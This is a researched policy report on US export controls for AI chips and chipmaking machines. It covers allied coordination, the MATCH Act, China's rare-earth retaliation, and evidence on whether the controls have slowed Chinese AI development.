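For AI chips themselves, foreign rivals are less of a concern for the United States, because American companies design most of the best ones. The difficulty is that these chips are made abroad. TSMC makes the H200's processor in Taiwan, and the finished chips can travel from there to the Malaysian operator without entering the United States. Under ordinary export law, only Taiwan and Malaysia could regulate the shipment, but two BIS rules allow the United States to regulate it too.

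The minimum-content rule, also called the de minimis rule, depends on what is inside a foreign product. An exporter applies it in three steps:

1. List the American parts in the product.
2. Keep only those that would need a US licence if somebody sent them to the same destination by themselves.
3. Add up their market value and divide it by the value of the whole product.

A foreign-made product is subject to US controls if the American parts in it that would need a licence exceed a set share of its value, usually 25 percent. Suppose a Japanese company sells China a $50 million machine with $18 million of American parts, of which $14 million would need a licence. The share is 28 percent, so the US controls apply. If engineers replace $2 million of the parts that would need a licence with Japanese ones, the share falls to 24 percent and the controls no longer apply.

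The Bureau of Industry and Security has made this harder by lowering the limit to zero for some products. Under its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), a single American chip of a controlled kind can be enough to bring certain advanced chipmaking machines for China under US control. Even a zero limit might miss the H200, though, because factories in Asia make nearly all of its hardware.

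The foreign direct product rule covers the H200 because it depends on how a product was made. It has several versions for different goods and buyers, but each asks roughly the same questions:

1. Is the product of a kind that the rule lists?
2. Is it the direct result of American technology or software, or does it come from a factory whose main equipment is?
3. Does the exporter know that it is going to a country, company or use that the rule names?

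If all three answers are yes, the product is subject to US controls, and the exporter then checks whether it needs a licence. The H200 is a listed chip. Nvidia designed it in California, and TSMC makes it with machines from American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research. Since November 2026, Malaysia has been one of the destinations for which exporters need a licence. A Taiwanese company must therefore apply to the US government for a licence before it ships the 10,000 chips to the Malaysian operator.

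The Commerce Department adopted the first version of the foreign direct product rule in 1959, but it had little effect on the chip trade until 2020, when the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used it against Huawei. TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei that May. In October 2022, BIS added versions for advanced AI chips and supercomputers.

The December 2024 rule went further for chipmaking machines. It covers a machine that contains a part from a factory with American equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security found American tools in so many chip factories that it says exporters should presume any chip was made with at least one. Since nearly every modern machine contains a chip, the rule can cover almost any machine of the listed kinds. Japanese engineers can no longer avoid the rule by replacing an American chip with a Taiwanese one.

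TSMC also has to presume that advanced processors it makes for others are controlled AI chips, unless it can show otherwise by a method that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) accepts. BIS's November 2026 rule left fewer of these methods for chip designers in places that need a licence for AI chips. A Chinese company that sets up a design office in Singapore will therefore find it harder to order a powerful chip from TSMC by claiming that it isn't a controlled AI chip.

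BIS has no police powers in Taiwan, so it enforces its rules there through foreign companies' need for American technology. It can cut off a company that disobeys, and TSMC could not run its factories for long without American machines, software and spare parts. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* lists fines and asset seizure as other possible penalties. All these penalties deter a large manufacturer much more than a small trading company with few assets.

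### What this reach costs

Allied governments dislike another country regulating their companies. A Dutch foreign ministry spokesperson called such measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The AI Diffusion Rule's tiers caused similar offence in 2025.

A similar dispute arose in 1982, when President Reagan ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a gas pipeline from the Soviet Union to Western Europe. European governments told their companies to carry on, and Reagan gave way within months, according to ChinaTalk. The pipeline mattered more to Europe than chip machines do, because European leaders wanted it for their energy supply. But the case still shows that American control over companies abroad depends on allied governments tolerating it, since a company cannot obey two contradictory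 orders.

Foreign manufacturers can also remove American parts from their products. After the United States tightened its rules on satellite exports in 1999, the European company now called Thales Alenia Space advertised satellites without controlled American components, and Chinese rockets launched several of them. Chip factories would have far more trouble replacing American machines, because some have no good substitute. Manufacturers are more likely to replace ordinary parts such as pumps, valves and control chips, because they can often find a Japanese or German supplier. The American supplier may then lose all of a customer's business, including parts for the machines that customer sells in Europe.

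### China's rare-earth controls

The target can also retaliate. China's strongest means of doing so is its control over rare earths, a group of 17 metals that manufacturers use in magnets, lasers and many other components. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) says China refines more than 90 percent of the world's supply.

China first required export licences for seven rare earth metals in April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs. On 9 October 2025, ten days after BIS adopted its 50% rule on ownership, Beijing announced controls on five more metals and, for the first time, on products made outside China. A foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to export a listed product if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of its value, or if its maker had used certain Chinese technology.

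Beijing had in effect written its own versions of the American content and direct-product rules, with a much lower content limit. A $10,000 component would have needed a Chinese licence if it contained $10 of Chinese rare earths, whereas the usual American limit would be $2,500 of American content. Officials would also have reviewed case by case any exports meant for making advanced chips or for AI research with potential military uses.

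The part that covered foreign products with Chinese content never took effect. After Xi and Trump met in South Korea at the end of October, China suspended the October measures for a year and the United States suspended the 50% rule. On 9 November 2026 China extended its suspension to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The American suspension ends on the same day.

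The April 2025 licences remain in force. They cover dysprosium and terbium, which Global Rift describes as critical for the strong magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. Beijing can therefore still slow deliveries to a particular buyer without announcing anything.

On 3 December 2024, the day after BIS released its rule on chipmaking machines and memory, China announced a separate ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in chips and weapons. According to *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, the ban is suspended until 27 January 2027, except for sales to American military users, which remain banned.

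These measures show that retaliation can work quickly, since the United States suspended its 50% rule after about six weeks. But they have the same weakness as American chip controls. Each threat gives buyers a reason to finance mines and refineries elsewhere, so China would lose customers in the long run. Until those refineries open, American officials have to weigh each new chip rule against the risk of a magnet shortage.

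Export controls can also hurt allies that did not write them. At the end of September 2025, the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips whose Chinese parent was on the Entity List. The government was concerned about how the company was run and denied acting for Washington, but the 50% rule had just threatened to put Nexperia under the same restrictions as its parent. China then stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and carmakers in Europe and Japan warned of shortages. In November, the Dutch suspended their order.

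### From CoCom to Wassenaar

During the Cold War, Western governments agreed on their export controls in advance through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). It began work in 1950 and eventually had 17 members, including Japan, Australia and most of NATO. The members kept common lists of goods to withhold from the Soviet bloc. A member that wanted to sell a listed item usually needed the consent of all the others, so the United States could veto a French computer sale without applying American law in France.

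CoCom could not make its members enforce its lists. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway secretly supplied the Soviet Union with equipment that could make quieter submarine propellers. The sales became public only in 1987. CoCom also depended on a common enemy, and its members dissolved it in 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996 and now has 42 members. They keep a common list of weapons and dual-use goods, and most copy it into their national law. It differs from CoCom in three ways that matter for chips:

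- **Consensus.** Every member must agree to any addition to the list, so a single country can block it.
- **Russian membership.** Russia belongs to the arrangement and can veto a control aimed at itself or at China, which does not belong.
- **National discretion.** Each government decides its own licence applications. If the Netherlands refuses to sell a machine, Japan may sell the same kind of machine to the same buyer. For some goods it has to tell the other members afterwards, but they can't stop the sale.

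Wassenaar is still useful because it gives officials in 42 countries the same technical description of each item. It also saves a government from explaining to its exporters why it has singled them out. But it was never likely to produce controls on AI chip exports to China. Mayer Brown's *Japan and the Netherlands Agree to New Restrictions on Exports* (2023) notes that the American rules of October 2022 went beyond what Wassenaar members had agreed.

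Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, some members of the Wassenaar Arrangement have worked around its consensus rule by adopting the same new controls separately. In 2024 Britain, Canada, France, Japan and others each restricted exports of quantum computers. America's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) followed in September with controls on quantum computers, some chipmaking machines and other items, and created a licence exception for trade in these items with countries that had adopted equivalent controls.

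### The understanding of 2023

The most important coordination on AI chips concerns the machines that make them. Three American companies (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA), one Japanese company (Tokyo Electron) and one Dutch company (ASML) dominate the market for these machines.

ASML makes lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon with light. Its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print the finest patterns, and it has never shipped one to China. Its older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines print coarser patterns. A factory can make fairly advanced chips with the best DUV machines by printing each layer several times, but this is slower and ruins more chips.

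After the United States imposed export controls in October 2022, it asked the Netherlands and Japan to join. Officials from the three countries reached an agreement in Washington on 27 January 2023. The governments did not announce it, so Swanson (2023), in *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing China's Access*, relied on people familiar with the agreement.

| Country | What it controlled | In force |
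|---|---|---|
| United States | Equipment for advanced chip factories in China, and Americans' help to them | October 2022 |
| Japan | 23 types of equipment, including machines for cleaning, coating, etching and lithography | 23 July 2023 |
| Netherlands | ASML's better DUV machines and some coating equipment | 1 September 2023 |

Neither Japan nor the Netherlands named China as the target or mentioned an agreement with Washington. They probably hoped to reduce the risk of retaliation, according to CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls*. If so, it did not work well, because China announced licence requirements for gallium and germanium on 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch published their rule.

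The secrecy also makes it hard to judge later complaints that the Dutch and Japanese have not kept their word, because without a published text, nobody outside the three governments can tell exactly what the two countries promised.

Japan's rules came into force more than nine months after the American rule, and the Dutch rules nearly eleven months after it. Chinese factories used the time to buy equipment, and China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 percent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 percent in the third. ASML said it was mostly filling older orders, many of them for plants that make simpler chips, so the rise overstates how much advanced equipment got through.

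The Dutch extended their controls to two older DUV models in September 2024 and to some measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025. The United States had already claimed authority over sales of those two models to advanced Chinese factories. When the Dutch took over the licensing, ASML could apply to its own government instead of the US government.

### Servicing and spare parts

The biggest remaining gap is the servicing of machines that China already has. According to ChinaTalk, American toolmakers are barred from servicing equipment in China's advanced factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron can still do so. Engineers stationed at the factory constantly adjust the machines, replace worn parts and repair breakdowns, and this work can bring in as much as a quarter of a toolmaker's income.

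If a factory's 30 lithography machines run 90 percent of the time with the maker's help but only 60 percent without it, losing that help cuts output by a third, as much as removing ten machines would. A ban on servicing can therefore limit output as much as a ban on many new sales, and it can also affect machines the factory stockpiled before the controls.

How far output would fall is uncertain. Some experts think the machines would stop working within a year, but ChinaTalk points out that most of the engineers are Chinese citizens whom ASML and Tokyo Electron hired locally, so Chinese factories could hire them. Parts are harder to replace than engineers. A DUV machine regularly needs new laser components, which usually come from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or from Gigaphoton in Japan, though Beijing RSLaser might supply some. Chinese companies already make etching and coating machines close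 to the best, but they are much weaker in lithography, so a servicing ban would hurt most there.

### Exempting countries with matching controls

BIS gives governments a reason to write their own rules by exempting shipments from certain countries from its foreign direct product rule for chipmaking machines. A shipment is exempt from the licence requirement if it comes from a country on BIS's list, which includes Japan, the Netherlands and most other European allies, or from any other country that has adopted equivalent controls. In both cases, the exporter must not have a Chinese parent company.

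ASML can therefore ship a covered machine from the Netherlands with only a Dutch licence. A South Korean company that ships a similar machine to China needs an American licence, because South Korea is not on the list. Once South Korea adopts equivalent controls, Korean officials will make these licensing decisions instead.

The two exemptions create different incentives. South Korea has to act to earn its exemption, whereas the Netherlands and Japan got theirs because they belong to groups such as Wassenaar and, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, "have the authority to control key SME [semiconductor manufacturing equipment] items of concern". They keep the exemption even if they use that authority less strictly than Washington would like. Exempting them was a sensible way to thank them for joining in 2023, but it left Washington with less influence over servicing.

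### The MATCH Act

In April 2026, members of Congress proposed the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act to restore that influence. One of its sponsors, Senator Pete Ricketts, complained that American restrictions were stronger than those of close allies and that this "puts American companies last" (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), the text as introduced, sets out a timetable:

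1. Within 60 days, US officials list the machines that China cannot yet make in large numbers at a comparable quality, and the factories to restrict. The list must include all immersion DUV machines, the more advanced kind of DUV.
2. American diplomats ask the allies that make such machines to stop selling them to China and to stop servicing equipment in the listed factories.
3. After 150 days, officials either certify that all these allies have complied or name those that haven't. They can extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally is taking concrete steps.
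4. For the countries named, the Commerce Department applies US controls directly to their machines and parts, and bans the servicing.

If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the Netherlands would have until 31 May, or 29 August with the extension. Officials could lift the American controls once an ally complied, and would have to restore them if it later weakened its own. The bill exempts existing foreign-owned factories in China, such as Samsung's, which should make it easier for South Korea to accept.

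The threat rests on the two rules that give BIS authority over foreign-made goods. The bill's definitions would cover a foreign machine containing either any controlled American content or a chip presumably made with American equipment. ASML could hardly build a machine that met neither test.

The Dutch government has campaigned hard against the bill. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that "the Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it", according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). He sought support from other European governments, and the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation.

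China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. According to Stanciuc, ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that a ban would push Chinese competitors to build their own machines faster. Nvidia made the same captive-market argument about chips. The argument is weaker for lithography, because Beijing was already spending heavily to replace ASML and Chinese companies were still far behind. It is stronger for coating and etching machines, where Chinese companies mainly lack customers.

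ChinaTalk sees an advantage in Congress making the threat, because Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent can then tell Chinese negotiators who ask for a concession that the matter is out of the administration's hands. Bessent told Congress that it was "very useful" to be able to "refer things to the Hill" in talks about investment. Beijing may not care whether the threat comes from Congress or the administration, and could restrict rare earths anyway. ChinaTalk also expects the law to make the controls almost impossible to change, though the House version would expire after five years.

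The act had passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee by the summer, and its supporters then tried to add it to the annual defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported on 8 December that Senator Ruben Gallego thought the act was too broad and might not be ready in time.

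A version of the MATCH Act nevertheless went into the bill, whose text a senior House Republican released later that day, according to Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*. They quote Chris McGuire, the former official who criticised the H200 approvals, as saying that negotiators had softened the measure. It would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical machines that China can buy today. The House could vote within days, and the Senate and the president would still have to approve the bill.

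### Investment rules abroad

Allies have done much less to restrict outbound investment. G7 leaders said in May 2023 that such measures could be important, but most of their countries have done no more than study them.

In January 2025 the European Commission recommended that member states review their investors' deals outside the EU in semiconductors, AI and quantum technology, going back to January 2021. It asked for a progress report by July 2025 and a full report by the end of June 2026. The recommendation is not binding and restricts no deals. The Commission wanted to find out whether European money and expertise were creating a security risk before proposing any rules. The United States, by contrast, banned some deals from the start of its programme.

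Britain has no separate programme for outbound investment. Under its National Security and Investment Act, ministers can examine some deals abroad if the foreign company or asset has a link to activities in Britain. In 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. That decision was closer to an export control than to a restriction on investment.

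Japan requires advance notice of outward investments in a few industries, such as weapons and leather goods, but not AI. South Korea focuses on technology. A company with "national core technology", which includes some methods for making memory chips, must notify the government or get its approval before transferring the technology abroad, including through a factory or joint venture.

Taiwan is much stricter because it regards investment in China as a question of survival. Its companies have needed official permission to invest in the mainland since the 1990s, and TSMC had to apply before it built a chip factory in Nanjing. The rule covers nearly all industries, so officials don't have to define AI to apply it.

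The result for the Shenzhen start-up that makes warehouse robots, and wants $5 million for a tenth of its shares, depends on where the investor lives:

| Investor | What the investor has to do |
|---|---|
| Californian | Notify the Treasury (banned under the proposed rule) |
| French | Nothing under an outbound investment rule |
| British | Normally nothing, unless the deal has a link to activities in Britain |
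| Japanese | No advance notice for this industry |
| South Korean | Report the investment under foreign exchange rules, and get approval if protected technology goes with it |
| Taiwanese | Get permission |

The Treasury's proposed rule would widen the gap between the restrictions on American investors and those on investors from most other countries. Rhodium Group notes that Washington could use the investment-screening clauses in its recent trade deals to press its partners to follow. Persuading them will probably be harder than it was for chipmaking machines, because in 2023 Washington had to win over only two governments, which supervised a handful of companies, while investment can come from dozens of countries. BIS also cannot use the foreign direct product rule to stop a French fund from investing.

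### Acting first and recruiting allies later

| | Alone | With allies |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Immediate, since BIS needs nobody's consent | Months or years |
| Coverage | American companies, and foreign ones that depend on American technology | Every supplier whose government joins, including its engineers and investors |
| Cost | American companies lose sales first, and others have a reason to avoid American parts | Allied companies share the losses, and the allies may want something in return |
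| Durability | Until a president trades the rule away or foreigners find substitutes | Until enough allies relax their own laws |

In 2022 the Biden administration tried to combine the speed of acting alone with the coverage of acting with allies. According to CSIS, it moved first because Chinese companies were buying equipment as fast as they could in anticipation of controls, and because it wanted to show allies that it would bear costs before asking them to.

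The plan worked fairly well for new machines. The United States had an agreement within four months and allied rules within eleven. In terms of the etching example, Japan joined before its companies had time to build many more machines. The plan worked less well for servicing, where the allies still had not matched the American ban four years later.

Part of the explanation is that once American engineers have left a Chinese factory, ASML and Tokyo Electron earn more the longer their governments delay. A government that acts first can weaken this incentive by starting with goods for which its companies have no foreign rivals, as BIS did with its 11 types of equipment, and delaying controls on other goods until allies are ready. It can also give allies a deadline at the outset. The MATCH Act would set one four years late, after allies have come to regard the servicing business as theirs.

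A deadline backed by American law may lead allies to write rules only as strict as the threat requires. Dutch customs officers and licensing staff have to enforce those rules, and can do so with more or less enthusiasm. A fund that compensated ASML for part of its lost sales might achieve more than the foreign direct product rule, though no American official has publicly offered one. The Senate's version of the act puts more weight on such "positive incentives" than the House's, according to ChinaTalk.

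Acting first also persuades allies only while the leader keeps giving up sales itself. In 2022 American toolmakers lost sales before anyone asked ASML to give up its own. In 2026 the United States approved nearly 880,000 AI chips for Chinese companies and arranged to take a share of the proceeds, so a Dutch minister can reasonably ask why ASML should lose billions to keep China from making chips that Nvidia is allowed to sell it. The defence bill might partly address that objection because, according to McGuire, it would also ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months.

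## Measuring what the controls have done

A Dutch minister may want to know what four years of American controls have achieved before giving up billions in ASML's sales. The effect of a control is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened if China had been free to buy chips after October 2022, so analysts have to estimate this counterfactual.

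The simplest way to measure a rule's effect is to compare China before and after it, but this also captures changes the rule didn't cause. For example, China's share of the world's AI computing power could fall from 15 to 10 percent after a rule because American companies greatly increased their purchases for unrelated reasons. A better method is to compare the change in the target with the change in a similar group that the rule did not affect. Economists can do this for companies, because a rule that affects 50 of them leaves thousands of others for comparison. It is much harder to do for China, because no unrestricted country has a similar AI industry.

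### China's share of computing power

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share of new computing power reached 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to 商傳媒's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same research. The report adds that China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips. The average chip in China is therefore about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere:

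(10 ÷ 18) ÷ (90 ÷ 82) ≈ 0.51

China's small share does not by itself show that the controls worked, because Chinese companies also have less money. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Even without the controls, Chinese companies might have bought far fewer chips than American ones.

Lack of money explains less well why Chinese companies use weaker chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B300 performs about 3.4 times as many operations per dollar as Huawei's best chip, so a company on a tight budget would have even more reason to buy from Nvidia. American controls are the more obvious explanation, although Beijing's own import restrictions have also played a part in 2026.

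These figures count chips by location, so a chip that a Chinese company rents in Johor counts as Malaysian. China's developers can therefore use more computing power than the 10 percent figure indicates.

### Huawei's output

Huawei is the best single indicator of whether China can replace American chips. At some point in the year before the H200 sales, it overtook Nvidia as China's largest source of AI computing power, Epoch AI reports, at least by the chips' rated speed. It is still small by world standards:

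| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power of the 2026 chips, in H100 equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

Epoch AI's median estimates put Huawei's computing output in 2026 at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, and using the extremes of the ranges raises that to only 6 percent. The 880,000 H100 equivalents are about as much computing power as BIS approved for sale to China in six months.

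Huawei's most powerful chip of 2026, the Ascend 950DT, calculates about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. An analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and projected that the gap would reach seventeen times by 2027. Epoch AI's figure for 2027 is almost the same. Both relied on the companies' published plans, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had used separate sources.

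The controls restrict Huawei's manufacturing as well as its customers' imports. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes its processors, cannot buy the best lithography machines and fits about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as TSMC does. High-bandwidth memory is even scarcer, and Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 shows how Huawei copes:

| Huawei chip | Number in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
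| 950PR | 750,000 | A slower kind, probably Chinese |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign, from stockpiles or smuggled in 2025 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled |

About a third of these chips depend on foreign memory that BIS has restricted since December 2024. Half use slower memory, which gives the 950PR half the bandwidth of the previous year's 910C. A company with free access to Korean memory would be unlikely to design its new chip this way, so the design is some of the best evidence that a control has had an effect.

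In 2025, a Huawei executive said that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American curbs, Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports. Huawei sells these chips and so has an interest in the claim, but the claim has some support. Huawei's 950DT may offer as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300, which could make it competitive for running trained models. Huawei also makes up for weak chips by linking 384 of them into one system.

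Satellite images provide a check on these estimates. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) used them, along with company disclosures, to estimate the capacity of a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100 equivalents. Cottier's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) puts this at 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American data center. China's total capacity can't be determined from one site, but a large hidden supply of chips would need many more buildings like it.

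### How far Chinese models lag

Restricting chips is only a means of slowing a rival's progress on frontier AI models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far each open-weight model lags by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high on an index of AI capability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind.

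Other researchers get longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity in October 2026, when the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had put the previous version of GLM four to seven months behind. In April, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, whereas DeepSeek estimated three to six months in its own paper, according to CFR.

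| Source | Model or models | Ability | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open-weight models | General | 3 |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models | General | 4 |
| UK AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 |

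Some of the disagreement comes from the tests. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* found that, across 17 benchmarks, open models lagged by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, deliberately or not, so the private figure is probably closer to the truth.

The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grew by a day each day after that. If Moonshot were China's only developer and always released a model 64 days behind, the average lag would be about 155 days with releases every six months and about 247 days with releases once a year.

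Part of the lag is also unrelated to China. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, even though Amazon can buy any chip. Comparing open models with closed ones therefore mixes the effect of chip controls with the effect of companies' decisions about what to publish. Officials could judge the controls better by comparing the best Chinese model with the best American one, whether open or closed.

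None of these figures shows a clear trend. Shen (2026) reported in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that analysts in July 2026 thought Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks". Raschka estimates that the model was 95 days behind when its weights were released, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was about as far behind in December. In cybersecurity, UK AISI found that the gap had narrowed from 6–10 months to 4–7 months, but a joint test by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 performed well below the newest frontier models on cyber tasks.

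A constant lag in months can also hide a growing gap in ability. If the leading models improve twice as fast as before, a developer three months behind trails by twice as much progress. CFR thinks the gap may be widening in this way, because American companies use AI to speed up the development of their next models.

### What Chinese developers say

DeepSeek's founder and the former head of Alibaba's Qwen models have both described a shortage of computing power. Moonshot appears to have one too. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that in July the company stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because demand exceeded its capacity. The pause is fairly weak evidence about the controls, since any company with a sudden success can run out of chips.

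Reports about release schedules are more useful. In The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), anonymous sources say Moonshot usually takes six months between major releases but expects to take a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November but missed the date. The November chip rule could delay the release until early 2027 or later.

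The chip rule took effect on 19 November, too late to explain much of the delay to a release planned for that month. One source partly blamed the delay on American companies' safeguards against distillation, a technique in which developers train a model on the answers of a more capable one. Those safeguards became more effective at about the time the rule took effect, so a slowdown in 2027 will have at least two possible causes.

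Some Chinese companies may be less vulnerable to losing access to rented Nvidia chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, a delivery company, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. If Meituan did so at a reasonable cost, losing the rented chips would delay a well-funded developer less than Moonshot expects.

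### What the controls cost American suppliers

The best evidence on costs comes from a study of companies, because economists can find a comparison group for them. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and colleagues, 2024), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compares American companies whose Chinese customers became subject to US export controls with similar American companies that had no such customers.

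The affected suppliers' shares did about 2.5 percent worse than expected around the announcements, an average loss of $857 million in market value per supplier and about $130 billion in total. Bank lending to these suppliers also fell, as did their profitability and employment. They became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including ones that BIS had not restricted, but the study found no sign that they replaced those customers with buyers at home or in friendly countries.

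The $130 billion measures what investors expected suppliers to lose, not actual lost sales, and investors can overreact. The study covers restrictions on particular Chinese firms, most imposed before the boom in AI chips. It can't show whether the restricted firms fell behind, which is the benefit officials hoped for.

Later work has examined whether lost sales lead to less research. *Decoupling Risks* (Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, 2025) projected that if American chip companies lost the Chinese market entirely, their sales would fall by about $77 billion in the first year and their research spending would fall by roughly a quarter. The research figure depends on the assumption that companies cut research when revenue falls. Nvidia's experience does not fit that assumption well, because demand elsewhere has far outweighed its losses in China.

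Substitution by Chinese suppliers is easier to see. Before the licensed H200 sales began, Nvidia's chief executive said of the company's share of the Chinese market, "we have now dropped to zero". Tom's Hardware reports this alongside Huawei's forecast of $12 billion in AI chip revenue for the year. Even if Nvidia would otherwise have earned all of that money, the loss would equal about a tenth of its revenue in one recent quarter. A supplier that sells mainly to Chinese chip factories has little other revenue to offset lost sales there.

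### Stockpiles, better algorithms and leaks

**Stockpiling** delays the effect of a control and can make it look like a failure. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues estimated in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025) that Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million processor dies made by TSMC, according to The Decoder. Each Ascend 910C chip needs two dies, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.45 million of these chips. Huawei shipped about 1.3 million AI chips of all kinds in 2024 and 2025. Its growth in those years is therefore weak evidence of what Chinese factories could make by themselves.

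**Better algorithms** let a developer do more with the same chips. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need about 27 months to match a model the leader has today:

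log₂(10) × 8 ≈ 27 months

The lags researchers have measured are much shorter. Algorithms have probably improved faster in recent years, and a developer can concentrate its chips on one training run, rent more abroad or distil a rival's model. The calculation shows why a tenfold shortage of chips doesn't make a country's models a tenth as good. It also shows that a country can have a short lag despite a severe shortage.

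Even a well-designed export control can fail if chips are smuggled past it. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling implies that China would have had about a third less computing power at the end of 2025 if enforcement had been perfect and nobody had replaced the smuggled chips. Even if the controls failed as BIS enforced them, stricter enforcement might make them work.

### Did the controls fail, or has their effect yet to arrive?

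Critics of the controls point to models like Kimi K3.1 Pro. They argue that if China can stay three months behind with a tenth of the world's computing power, denying it chips has achieved little except to create a market for Huawei. Supporters answer that the gap would be even smaller without the controls, and that stockpiled and rented chips have delayed much of the effect.

A three-month lag fits both accounts, so arguing about it settles nothing. Other measures should come out differently:

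| Measure | If the controls failed | If the effect is delayed | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's output once foreign memory runs out | Keeps growing fast | Stalls, or relies on weaker memory | Half of its 2026 chips use slower memory |
| Time between releases, for developers that rented chips abroad | Unchanged | Grows more than for other developers | Moonshot expects it could double |
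| Chinese price of restricted chips | Close to the price elsewhere | Far above it | H200 servers cost about three times as much as a year earlier |

The evidence on chips favours supporters of the controls. Chinese companies pay high prices for restricted chips, and Huawei has redesigned its products around the memory it can get. The evidence on models is much weaker. It suggests that some Chinese developers would have moved faster with more chips, but nobody has shown whether they would now be one month behind American developers or level with them.

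Researchers could estimate the effect of the November 2026 rule by comparing developers that relied on foreign rentals with developers that mostly used chips inside China. If the time between releases rises from six months to eleven for the renters, and from six to eight for the others because of distillation safeguards, the extra three months is a reasonable estimate of the rule's effect. The estimate would be wrong if the renters had also relied more on distillation, so researchers would have to check that first.

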